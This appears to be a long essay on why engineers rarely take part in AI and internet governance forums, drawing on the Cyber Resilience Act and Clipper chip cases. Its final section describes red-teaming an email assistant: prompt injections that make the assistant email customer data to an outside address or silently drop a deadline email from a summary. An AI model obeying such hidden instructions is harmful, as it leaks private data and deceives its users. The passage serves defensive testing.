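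The summit's twenty-year review ended in December 2025 without fully settling whether the technical community is a distinct group. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) repeatedly names the technical community among the participants whose involvement governments value. The coalition had praised a draft for recognising the community as a distinct group (CADE, *Technical community coalition urges stronger commitments on IGF funding, coordination and openness*), and it also welcomed the final version (CADE, *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*). But the document also reaffirms the 2005 working definition of internet governance, in which only governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply the rules. Its text on the AI Dialogue refers only to "Governments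 and all relevant stakeholders".

### Whether the category covers AI developers

Nobody has the authority to say who belongs to the technical community. Levinson and Marzouki (2015) found in *IOs and the Technical Communities In The Internet Governance Institutional Complex* that the term had never been precisely defined, especially for individuals, and that people and organisations joined mainly by declaring themselves members. Cooperative bodies can work well this way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal members and charges no dues. But self-declaration is little help to someone registering for a forum that requires a signed letter.

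Existing definitions of the technical community differ. The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism defines its members as those whose daily work is running the core systems that keep the internet going. Nearly all of the 22 organisations that endorsed its submission to the twenty-year review are registries, registrars or associations of them. The coalition says it doesn't represent the whole technical community. The Nairobi maintainer doesn't fit its description of members, because a failure of her library would stop some chatbots from answering but wouldn't stop the internet.

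The Internet Society's blog post *How the Technical Community Runs the Internet* (2025) gives a much wider definition. It includes "service creators and vendors" that supply software applications and platforms, such as social media, online shopping, payments and cloud computing. Many AI products would qualify, and the maintainer could reasonably argue that she belongs. But so could the largest technology companies, which already attend as the private sector and can pay people to take part full-time. She might therefore have little influence within the category even if she were admitted.

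Some people in internet governance have noticed the gap. *Engaging technical operators throughout the internet stack*, a workshop proposal for the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, called for deliberate outreach beyond those who maintain the domain-name system. The organisers wanted to attract data-centre operators, broadband system administrators and "AI-focused network engineers". This list includes only people who run networks and leaves out, for example, a developer who builds a hiring tool on top of a language model.

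The dispute over the technical community therefore explains little of engineers' absence from the AI Dialogue. The maintainer would have needed a letter to register as civil society if Gill's three-group model had prevailed, and she would still have needed one with a separate technical category. The dispute matters more for who gets to represent technical expertise. Internet operators won that argument partly because they have permanent organisations with staff who follow UN drafts from one revision to the next. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) cites their coalition as one example of what it calls unprecedented coordination among stakeholders during the review. Individual developers rarely have anyone to follow the drafts for them.

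### Open doors and busy people

Some technical businesses stay away from forums that would admit them. In his 2024 analysis, Datysgeld observed that hosting providers, which store and serve other people's websites, rarely attend internet standards bodies, even though participants in those bodies regularly refer complaints to hosting providers. Cloud companies and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to users, are also much less visible than their importance would suggest. He attributes this to newer companies concentrating on their business and leaving policy to organisations that were there from the start. His roughly 15 years of experience in the field make him a good witness, but he provides no attendance figures and no interviews with those who stay away.

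Lack of awareness may be the larger obstacle for open-source developers. Barkha Manral, founder of the India Internet Research Organisation, argued in a 2026 talk proposal for an Indian open-source conference that "the barrier is awareness, not eligibility", because ICANN accepts public comments and anyone can propose a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum. This is plausible for those two bodies but wrong for the UN Dialogue, which the maintainer was ineligible to attend.

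### Concern for the public among engineering students

Another explanation is that engineers learn to see public questions as outside their work. The sociologist Erin Cech tested part of this idea in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), using surveys of more than 300 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at four American colleges: MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin and Smith. The students answered surveys throughout their degrees and again 18 months after graduation.

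Students rated how important they considered their professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, social consciousness, covered aims such as improving society and helping people in need. Cech found that students' concern for public welfare fell significantly over the course of their education. Their commitments were related to how much their programmes emphasised these concerns, which suggests that colleges could lessen the decline.

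Cech attributes engineers' disengagement to three beliefs common in engineering culture. The first is that engineering is purely technical and should exclude politics. The second is that technical skill matters more than social skill, so a student who asks who a design will harm seems off topic. The third is that people generally get what they deserve, which makes injustice look less like a problem for engineers to solve. Someone who held all three beliefs might see little value in attending a UN meeting on AI.

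A later study found a more mixed pattern. Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney, in *Changes in the Social Responsibility Attitudes of Engineering Students Over Time* (2016), surveyed mechanical, civil and environmental engineering students at five institutions three times between September 2012 and March 2014. They asked about students' sense of a duty to help people and society through their profession. This sense of duty did not change significantly for 57% of students, fell for 23% and rose for 20%. The two studies used different questions and periods, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it makes a general decline look less certain.

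Neither study supports a confident claim about AI forums. Both followed engineering students in the United States, and many software developers never took an engineering degree. Cech's students were also growing up while they studied, and following engineers alone can't fully separate the effects of age from those of training. Above all, neither study measured whether people who cared less about public welfare went on to avoid policy work. An engineer might care deeply about public welfare and still think a committee is a poor way to serve the public.

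### What working developers feel able to do

Research on people in software jobs suggests that lack of concern is not the main reason engineers are absent. David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people in software and interviewed 21, across five continents, for *It's about power* (2023). They let people describe their own ethical concerns instead of asking about a fixed list of principles such as fairness. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to people's doubts about whether their whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising.

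The participants often lacked the power to act on these concerns. Insecure personal circumstances made objecting risky, and their organisations' incentives worked against them. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough if they have no means of resolving them. People with strong concerns were probably more likely to take part, so the study can't show how common such concerns are, but it does show that silence is weak evidence of indifference. The study concerns decisions inside organisations. An engineer who can't get her own manager to change a product may see little point in addressing an ambassador, though the study did not test this.

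Software is also built in layers, so engineers can easily believe that someone else is responsible. Widder and the anthropologist Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Under guidelines on responsible AI, engineers should consider how their systems might cause harm, but many of those interviewed thought this was beyond their power, abilities or responsibilities. Each had built one component, and they often assumed that the person before or after them in the chain would deal with the harm.

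Suppose, for example, that the furniture shop's chatbot reveals one customer's address to another. The company that supplied the model can say that it never had access to the database. The Nairobi maintainer can say that the shop should have restricted what her library was allowed to read. The shop's developer can say that he left the library on its default settings and expected those to be safe. Each has a point, so if an AI forum asked for comments on accountability, each could honestly conclude that the invitation was meant for one of the others.

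Widder and Nafus did not study attendance at forums either, but their explanation, unlike indifference, can account for conscientious engineers staying away. An engineer can test her own component thoroughly and still regard the rules for the finished system as someone else's responsibility.

### What employers let engineers say

The most useful things an engineer could tell a forum are often things her employer wants to keep secret. She may know how many customers an outage affected, which safeguard the company switched off before a launch, or why nobody can reconstruct an incident from the logs. Employment contracts commonly protect such information, and an engineer who is unsure exactly what hers covers could breach it by speaking at a public meeting with government officials.

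Staff at the leading AI companies have described this restriction themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. Several signed anonymously. The month before, OpenAI had said it would release former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after the news site Vox reported that people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned.

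These cases involve pressure on staff at two companies, mostly over warnings about dangerous AI. They are weaker evidence about a hospital's database administrator who wants to comment on a draft definition. She may have no gag clause but still need approval to speak in public, or think she does, and the safest course is to say nothing. Some meetings have rules meant to reduce the risk. The discussion groups at the July 2026 meeting after the Dialogue used the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. A colleague in the room would still know who spoke.

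Companies also have people whose job is to speak to governments. Sending them makes sense for the company, because a policy manager knows which commitments the firm can keep, and an engineer might accidentally promise something in answer to a friendly question. But the policy manager usually has to get the technical facts from engineers beforehand, and can't easily ask them during the discussion how a new proposal would affect the product. The UN's letter requirement favours sending policy staff but doesn't require it. How often they take places that engineers wanted is unknown, since the forums don't publish attendance by occupation and companies don't publish internal travel requests.

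### Telling the causes apart

The exclusion of unaffiliated individuals from the UN Dialogue is the best documented of these causes, because the UN stated it in writing. The difficulty of travelling from poorer countries is also well supported. Governments acknowledged in the December 2025 text that people from many developing countries face "financial, technical and institutional constraints" in taking part. Some AI company staff have said that confidentiality agreements restricted them. Researchers have documented the attitudes behind professional culture and divided responsibility, but not their effect on attendance. Lack of awareness and displacement by policy staff are plausible causes, but there is little direct evidence for either.

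A documented barrier may explain only a few absences. The letter rule would have stopped the maintainer if she had applied, but it doesn't explain the absence of a developer who had never heard of the Dialogue. The Internet Governance Forum is more open to individuals, yet a Google engineer at its 2025 meeting was surprised to meet so few others like himself. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that removing the letter requirement would not by itself bring many programmers to Geneva.

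Surveys could help, but the best-known ones cover other topics. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers focused on tools, jobs and attitudes to AI. ISACA's surveys found more security staff helping with their employers' AI policies each year, so a growing number of technical people evidently do policy work when it is part of their job. A survey about the forums would need to ask developers whether they had heard of a particular meeting, considered going, asked for permission and applied, and where in that process they stopped.

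Some evidence is already available in the written submissions to the first Dialogue, which the UN has published. Researchers could count how many of the individuals who wrote in build or run software for a living. Writing in required no letter, visa or time off, so if engineers are common in this group, the barriers to attending in person probably matter a great deal. If they are almost as scarce as at the meetings, most engineers probably stayed away for other reasons.

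## The argument for including engineers, and the objections to it

Engineers' absence from AI governance forums matters only if the rules, or the talks that lead to them, are worse for it. The case for thinking so has four premises:

1. Rules misfire when the people who write them don't know how the systems are built and run.
2. Practitioners know things about those systems that researchers, executives and officials don't.
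3. Officials can't get this knowledge as well from reports, consultants or AI models.
4. When practitioners take part, their knowledge reaches the rules at an acceptable cost.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. For example, a forum might badly need engineers' knowledge but get all of it from a good report, so no engineer would have to attend. AI law offers few tests of these claims so far, since the EU's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. A recent European dispute about software security and an American one from thirty years ago are better documented.

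### Open source in the draft Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes manufacturers responsible for the security of most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. They must handle security flaws throughout a support period and put the CE mark on the product, as makers of toys and radios already do. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The main obligations apply from December 2027.

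Recital 10 of the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) excluded open-source software supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's articles.) But it listed charging for technical support as one possible sign of commercial activity, and many open-source developers give their software away and earn a little by supporting it. Suppose the Nairobi maintainer had charged a German software company €500 to help it install her library. Under the draft, she might have counted as a manufacturer, with the duties that follow, for a library that everyone else downloads free.

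Critics feared that this would drive volunteers away. Lucas Lasota, in his book chapter *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*, reports the complaint that people who took small donations to maintain a project would bear the same compliance costs as corporations selling software. The Internet Society added in *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022) that some open-source tools would count as critical products, which an outside body would have to assess.

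In April 2023, twelve organisations, including the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, signed the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (Harris, 2023). They wrote that the open-source community had been "underrepresented" and that the EU was about to regulate more than 70% of Europe's software "without an in-depth consultation".

The careful wording was justified because there had been chances to comment. The Commission opened a call for evidence in March 2022, six months before the draft (Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022, *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)*). Bert Hubert counted 109 organisations that had sent feedback by the time he wrote *The EU's new Cyber Resilience Act is about to tell us how to code*. Eclipse and the Open Source Initiative both supported OpenForum Europe's reply on recital 10, *The CRA and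 Open Source Software*.

Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, a Dutch non-profit that develops open-source internet software, partly blames developers themselves. In *What I learned in Brussels* (Aertsen, 2024), he says "we were too late" because he and his colleagues noticed the proposal only after it was published, though he adds that the EU could have consulted them in time.

### What changed in the text

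Over the next year and a half, legislators rewrote much of what the law says about open source. By Lasota's count, the term appeared in one recital of the draft and 57 times in the final text, across ten recitals and thirteen articles.

| Matter | Draft of 2022 | Final law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid technical support | May be a sign of commercial activity | May be a sign of commercial activity, unless the price only recovers actual costs |
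| Donations | Recital 10 does not mention them | May be a sign of commercial activity if they exceed costs, but not if the developer has no intention of making a profit |
| Components meant for other companies' products | Recital 10 has no separate rule | Covered only if the original developer makes money from them |
| Organisations that support open-source projects | No separate category | "Open-source software stewards", with light duties and no fines |
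| Outside assessment of higher-risk products | Required for some open-source products | Open-source manufacturers may assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation |

A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable, without being its manufacturer. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws and severe incidents. In *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) call these duties light and expect most large foundations to have suitable policies already. They think reporting may be harder because foundations mostly develop software rather than run it, so they may not see the attacks.

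The Nairobi maintainer is not a steward, because she is an individual. If she makes no money from her library, she has no duties under the law. The law could apply to her if she sold support at a profit. A European manufacturer that builds the library into its product must check it with appropriate care, for example by looking at its history of security updates, and must tell her about any flaw it finds.

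This looks like a rule that would have gone wrong because its drafters misunderstood how open-source developers support themselves, and Lasota reads it that way. But the draft never took effect, so the harm was only predicted, and the people predicting it wanted an exemption. Some foundations warned that the law might block the online distribution of open-source software in the EU, and Ruohonen and Timmers suspect this warning may have been part of an aggressive lobbying strategy. The episode supports the first premise, but less firmly than a law that had gone wrong in practice would.

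### Whether lobbying by firms explains the changes

Companies and volunteers wanted many of the same changes. In March 2023 GitHub (2023), the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, asked legislators to move the open-source exemption from the recitals into Article 2, which defines the law's scope. It also wanted technical support, consulting and sponsorship left out altogether. At least four of the open letter's twelve signatories are business associations. The Linux Foundation, whose European arm also signed, gets much of its funding from large technology companies. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) attributes the steward category to conversations with "the open source community", though GitHub had itself lobbied on the same subject.

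The lobbying explanation fits the general direction better than the details. GitHub got only part of what it asked for. The exemption still depends on recitals, and paid support is exempt only when it is sold at cost. Lasota describes corporate-minded demands to exclude liability entirely, but manufacturers remain responsible for the whole product, including the open-source parts they didn't write. Legislators also required manufacturers that write a fix for a flaw in somebody else's component to share it with whoever maintains the component, which costs firms money and helps maintainers. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups with no software business to protect, also asked for an exemption for projects run by non-profits and very small firms.

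Lobbying by firms explains about equally well why the law became kinder to open source, but somewhat less well why it took this form. None of these accounts traces a changed sentence in the law to a particular submission, and Ruohonen and Timmers say only that "perhaps" the lobbying succeeded. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company can lobby with accurate information that it got from developers. Its lobbyists will pass on what developers know about the burden of a rule when the company would bear that burden too, but they have less reason to pass on what developers know about the company's own neglect.

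The campaign took a lot of time from the people who joined it. Aertsen was involved for 17 months, far longer than an unpaid maintainer could spare, and he concluded that "we got lucky on this one". He also warned that policymakers who see open source as neatly organised are probably talking only to its industry side.

The public may have lost something too. Authorities can't fine stewards, so Ruohonen and Timmers have a small doubt about whether the law deters stewards from ignoring their duties.

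The blog post *The CRA is not about open source* (2026) is harsher. It argues that the exemptions are about as good as exemptions get but do nothing to maintain the software. The law creates no maintenance fund and doesn't require manufacturers to contribute to the projects they use. A manufacturer worried about the Nairobi library can replace it, patch a private copy or file a scanner's report, none of which pays the maintainer. Officials can now point to the Act when asked what they are doing about open-source security, although a product-safety law was never likely to fund maintenance.

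If that is right, the text reflects developers' knowledge of what the rules would break, but mostly not their knowledge of what would make open source safer. Late participation makes this outcome likely. The Commission had already chosen to regulate products by the time developers got involved, so developers could only argue about who should be exempt.

### Matt Blaze and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip called Clipper, which would scramble phone calls but let police with a wiretap order decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher in secret. Each chip had its own key, and the government would hold a copy split between two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow.

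The wiretap feature depended on a 128-bit block that the sending chip transmitted with every encrypted conversation. The block contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the conversation's key encrypted with the chip's own key (80 bits), and a checksum for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). Police could use the serial number to request the chip's key, then use that key to recover the conversation's key. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

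Matt Blaze, then starting out at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked how well the chip enforced this. The NSA had given him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. As he recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he connected the card to his computer and tried feeding it altered blocks. The receiving chip had no way to check the serial number or the scrambled key, because it didn't know the other chip's secrets. It could test only the checksum, and 16 bits allow just 2¹⁶, or 65,536, values. A random block therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of n random blocks would pass was:

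P = 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)ⁿ

After 65,536 attempts, the chance of success is about 63%. Someone who kept trying would eventually get a block that the other chip accepted but that was useless to the police, and could then use the government's strong cipher without its back door.

The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. On 2 June 1994, NIST, the US standards agency, issued the government's reply, *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST pointed out that the flaw affected only the wiretap feature and exposed nobody's conversations. It also quoted Blaze's draft, which said that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a phone call. NIST said government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the feature and had accepted this.

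The finding did not settle the policy. Clipper faded away, but the government spent several more years trying to revive key escrow in other forms before relaxing its export rules on encryption at the end of the decade. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that the scheme would have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target and the chip required expensive hardware when software could increasingly do the same job almost for free.

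Clipper is awkward evidence for including engineers, because engineers designed it. The weakness came to light when Blaze, who was outside the design team, obtained the hardware and was free to publish. He was also a researcher by profession, although his work on the card was much like a security tester's, and he influenced the debate without a seat on any committee. The case is better evidence for letting outsiders test a technical scheme before a government commits to it than for adding engineers to the body that writes it.

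### Doing the job and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish two kinds of expertise that bear on the second and third premises. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while those with only interactional expertise can't, but can discuss it competently with those who do, follow their arguments and notice when a claim sounds wrong. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. In a test reported in 2006, nine physicists compared his written answers to questions about the field with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

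If a sociologist can do that, a policy adviser can learn to talk competently about databases and language models, which counts against the view that only practitioners can represent practical knowledge. But in Collins and Evans's account, people acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners. Reading gives them something weaker, and an adviser who loses contact with the field will slowly fall behind it.

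Suppose a committee drafts a rule that a company must record every query its AI system sends to a database. An official who has read several good reports on AI might approve it as written. An adviser who has spent a year talking to engineers might ask what counts as a query, having heard them complain about retries. The Nairobi maintainer knows that when a query fails, her library rewrites it and tries again, so one customer's question can produce five records. She also knows that the library sometimes reuses a stored answer and sends no query, which leaves a gap in the record where an investigator may want to look. The queries contain names and addresses, so the log would become a second store of personal data that someone could steal. She could propose different wording and test it on her own computer that evening.

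The adviser might manage most of this alone, and could phone her for the rest. The committee needs access to someone with contributory expertise at the right moment, which may or may not mean giving that person a seat.

There is little direct evidence of what practitioners add to AI rules. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, describe a workshop at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. He and his co-author reduced parts of the EU's AI Act to 14 requirements. Three groups of staff compared these with their existing practice and suggested ways to comply. The format was meant to draw on staff's unwritten knowledge of their own workflows, which a governance officer working alone would lack. Some requirements matched what the developers already did or wanted to do anyway. This plausibly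 supports the second premise, but it comes from one small company whose products were not high-risk, and the study didn't compare the workshop's results with what an officer could have produced alone.

The third premise is the weakest of the four. In the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission had missed how open-source projects fund themselves, which a think tank could explain in a letter. Consultants who have recently run such systems also have contributory expertise, although they may be expensive and want to please their clients.

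AI models weaken the premise further. The Nairobi library's code is public, so an official could ask a current model to read it, run it against a test database and count the records that the draft rule would produce. The official would have to think of that test, but a model can also check a draft clause by clause for similar problems. It can't report what nobody has written down or what companies keep private, such as the fact that two large users of the library switched off logging because it slowed their websites. The premise therefore holds best for undocumented experience of running systems and poorly for anything an outsider could learn from published code.

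### Engineers and questions of value

Governance also has to settle questions on which technical skill confers no special authority, such as whether police should be able to listen to encrypted calls, or whether a volunteer should be liable for a flaw in software she gave away. Hubert's *EU CRA* observes that food poisoning is just as bad for your health whether you got it at a charity event or a restaurant. Someone hurt by insecure software could make the same point about the open-source exemption. Developers can explain what liability would do to their projects, but they have no better claim than the injured person to decide who should bear the loss.

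The objection goes further, because technical decisions often involve value judgements. If the maintainer sets her library to refuse searches across customers' records by default, she is putting privacy ahead of convenience. An engineer invited to a forum as a neutral expert might make many such choices on everyone's behalf, and the other delegates might not notice the value judgements in them.

Keeping engineers out wouldn't remove these judgements, however, because someone would still choose the default, probably later and in private. People also can't weigh values sensibly if they are wrong about what they are trading. Clipper's supporters asked the public to accept government access to calls in exchange for help in catching criminals. Blaze found that criminals who took some trouble could avoid that access, though his finding didn't show whether such a trade was acceptable. Engineers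 can supply this kind of information without having more say in the decision than anyone else, provided they state the choices in terms that others can dispute.

### Employers and capture

Engineers also have interests, and most have employers. Capture, in which a rule-making process comes to serve those it is meant to regulate, is a particular danger because officials need engineers for information that they can't easily check themselves. If a company's engineer says that a safeguard would take two years to build, few people in the room can contradict her. She may be sincere but have absorbed her employer's idea of what is reasonable.

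Industry already uses the argument from practical knowledge. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says in its written submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the private sector should take part on an equal footing with governments because it brings "practical insight" into how AI works in real settings. In the same submission, CCIA asks the Dialogue not to seek to establish binding frameworks. A firm's experience of running AI systems may well be relevant to how a rule should work, but it doesn't follow that there should be no rule.

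Excluding engineers would do little about this, since companies would still send lobbyists, and firms and consultancies already hold more than half the places on the European committee for AI standards. An engineer from a hospital or a bank, or one with no employer, might be the only person present who could say that the two-year estimate is too high. This reply justifies including engineers only in a forum that recruits beyond the large AI companies and makes participants disclose who pays them.

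Even an independent engineer has interests of her own. The Nairobi maintainer, for example, would probably prefer rules that mean less paperwork for her. Employers also vary in how freely they let engineers speak. Some AT&T executives could not understand why anyone at the company would publish a flaw in a system it was selling, and Blaze was free to do so because his managers at Bell Labs defended him. Engineers who take part in a forum may not all have managers who would do the same.

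### A preference for technical fixes

People tend to see the problems they know how to solve, and engineers know how to change software. An engineer asked about a hiring tool that rejects too many older applicants may suggest adjusting the model, when the better question is whether the employer should use the tool at all.

Tallam's (2025) *Engineering Risk-Aware, Security-by-Design Frameworks*, which argues for an engineering-first approach, gives an example of the habit. The paper lists uncertainty about who is accountable for a decision to use force as one of the challenges of military AI. Its proposals for the future include tamper-evident records that trace data from sensor to action. Such records could help an investigator work out what happened, but they can't determine whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer should answer for it. Tallam does say that ethicists and social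 scientists should help to describe AI's effects on society, so an engineering-first approach need not exclude other disciplines.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found a related bias in the start-up workshop. Staff gave priority to requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. A regulator may need the documents those requirements produce, because it can't watch the developers work. If engineers alone had decided which requirements to keep, they might have dropped the ones that let outsiders check their work.

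Engineers can also say that a technical fix won't work. Clipper was a technical fix for a political disagreement about wiretaps, and many of its sharpest critics were cryptographers. Some of the software workers whom Widder, Zhen and colleagues interviewed had doubts about their whole industry, which no technical fix would resolve. The bias toward technical fixes is real enough that engineers shouldn't draft rules alone, but it is a poor reason to exclude them, because the lawyers and officials who would otherwise do the drafting can also be too hopeful about technology.

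### Good proposals from people without technical training

Useful ideas about AI policy also come from people without technical backgrounds. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for public comments on how to hold AI systems and their makers accountable. The AI company Imbue analysed about 1,450 of the replies. It reports in *Where are the good policy ideas?* that some of the best came from non-technical sources, which it says challenges the idea that people need technical AI expertise to take part in policy debates.

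Imbue counted 1,262 individuals, 76 non-profits, 52 corporations, 31 industry groups and 27 academic groups among the commenters. Individuals made up 87% of the total, and many of them described specific worries, such as losing their livelihood or having someone use their likeness without permission. Corporations often proposed measures without naming the harm they would prevent. A forum full of people who build AI could easily repeat that mistake, and someone who has lost work to an AI system may describe the harm better than the person who configured it.

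The analysis can't show how much technical knowledge matters, though. Imbue sorted commenters by type of organisation and did not count how many good ideas came from people with and without technical training. It would have counted an engineer writing from home as an individual. Imbue had also submitted a comment, and it judged the proposals by its own framework. Of the 20 corporations that used the phrase "risk-based" about regulation, only Imbue opposed the approach, so other readers might have favoured different proposals.

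Even taken at face value, the finding refutes only the claim that people need technical expertise to take part. It does not show whether a non-technical person's good idea would work in a real system. A retired teacher might propose that people should be able to see every decision an AI system has made about them. The teacher needs no engineer to justify that aim, but turning it into a duty that companies can carry out and regulators can check requires someone who knows which decisions the system records.

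### The version that survives

AI rules can succeed without engineers holding seats in the forums, contrary to the strong version of the argument for including them. Well-informed intermediaries can convey much of what engineers know, AI models can extract a growing share of the rest from public code, and both Blaze and the critics of the Cyber Resilience Act were heard without a seat.

A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. When a rule depends on how systems behave in use, a few people who currently build, run or secure such systems should examine the draft while its basic approach can still change. They should come from several kinds of employer, with some who have no employer, and should declare who pays them. Their evidence should carry weight on whether the rule would work and what it would break, but no more weight than anyone else's on what the rule is for.

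This version of the argument also applies much more strongly to some bodies than to others. A standards committee mostly writes clauses that an engineer can test, but a two-day discussion that ends in a summary produces few of them. The argument therefore gives the Nairobi maintainer no claim to a place at the UN Dialogue. But when JTC 21 drafts a requirement on how companies must control the open-source components in their AI systems, it should ask someone who maintains such a component what would happen if a company tried to comply.

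## What engineers and security testers contribute to AI red-teaming

When engineers tell a committee that a safeguard will fail, they often know because they or a colleague tried to break it. Their training helps them find weaknesses, and it helps at least as much with the duller work before and after, such as listing everything a system can access and checking that a repair has worked. It helps much less with deciding what counts as harm.

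### Planning a test of an email assistant

Suppose a freight company wants to give its 400 employees an AI assistant that reads the company's email. Employees will ask it to summarise the morning's messages, find an old quotation, or write and send a reply. A large AI company supplies the model, and the library from Nairobi lets the assistant look up shipments in the freight company's database. Before the launch, the freight company hires a red team for three weeks.

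The team and the company first agree the scope in a written document, which security testers call the rules of engagement. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) say in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that it should limit what the testers may do, protect them legally if they act in good faith, and settle when they may publish. An engineer will notice what the document leaves out, for example that the model runs on its supplier's servers, which the freight company has no authority to let anyone attack. She will also want a copy of the whole system filled with invented email, because a successful attack on the real one might send a customer something strange.

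The next step is the threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, what they can already do, and what damage could follow. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft's AI red team describes each attack by the system under test, the person acting, their methods, the weakness and the impact. In one example, a scammer uses prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a message, to make a similar email assistant show its user a malicious link.

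They recommend starting from the impact and working backwards to how it could happen. At the freight company, the worst outcome might be a customer's confidential prices reaching a competitor. An employee with no hostile intent could also cause a leak by asking for "everything on the Hamburg contract" and receiving a colleague's disciplinary letter because it mentions Hamburg. An engineer can also tell the team which threats to leave for later. Any stranger can email the company, but very few people can edit its database, so the team should begin with attacks sent by email.

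The team then maps the assistant's components and their permissions, and here an engineer's training probably matters most.

| Component | What it does | What the team needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail search | Selects the messages that the model reads | Whether a stranger's message can get selected |
| Message filter | Blocks messages that look like attacks | Whether it also checks attachments |
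| Language model | Writes answers and chooses which tools to use | How often it obeys instructions inside a message |
| Sending tool | Sends email in the employee's name | Whether the employee must approve each message |
| Database library | Searches shipment records | Whose permissions it uses |

Someone who has installed such systems will be suspicious of the last row. Before the team tries any attacks, she checks the settings and finds that the library logs in to the database with an administrator's account, which can read every customer's records. This is already the team's most important finding. Whoever installed the library used that account to get things working on the first day and meant to change it later.

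*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. To succeed, a message had to reach the model, get past the defence in place, and make the model send an email with exactly the right contents. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 different messages. About 29,000 of those messages triggered the sending tool, but only about 3,000 also evaded the defences.

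A tester who looked only at the model's behaviour would therefore have counted roughly ten times as many successes as one who followed the attack to the end. Both numbers are useful. An engineer would test the freight company's model, filter and sending tool separately and then together to learn which one stopped each attack. If the filter stopped nearly all of them, a small change to it could undo the company's protection.

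### From a strange result to a repair

On the fourth day, one of the testers' messages works. The assistant follows a hidden instruction and emails one customer's shipment list to an outside address. When the tester sends the same message again, nothing happens.

Ordinary software usually fails the same way each time under the same conditions, but a language model can respond differently to identical text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed attacks that had succeeded in a competition and found that many failed the second time, even against the same model. To reproduce a failure in an email assistant, for example, an engineer saves the exact message, the model's version and settings, the contents of the mailbox, and the log of which tools the assistant used. She then restores the mailbox to its earlier state and sends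 the message 100 times, and the attack might succeed only twice.

She then changes one condition at a time. The attack still works occasionally with a shorter mailbox. When she replaces the administrator's account with an ordinary employee's, the assistant still tries to send the list, but the database returns only the records the employee may see. The model sometimes follows instructions from strangers and the administrator's account gives it too much access, but the second fault is much easier to repair.

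The team must also rate the severity, which depends on how much damage the failure could do and how easily someone could cause it. An engineer can explain to a manager why an attack that succeeds only twice in 100 attempts may still be serious. Sending an email costs almost nothing, the attacker needs no password, and the employee might never notice. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to leave no sign in the assistant's final answer. In one of their scenarios, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The engineer needs others to help complete the rating. The sales manager knows what a competitor could do with a shipment list, and a lawyer knows whether the company would have to tell its customers.

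Limiting what the assistant can reach is a more reliable repair than telling the model to ignore instructions in emails. The added instruction may help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information it has received. The company therefore gives the library each employee's own database permissions and requires approval before the assistant writes to an address it has never used. An engineer who has watched people use such systems will add that if the approval box appears thirty times a day, employees will soon click "yes" out of habit.

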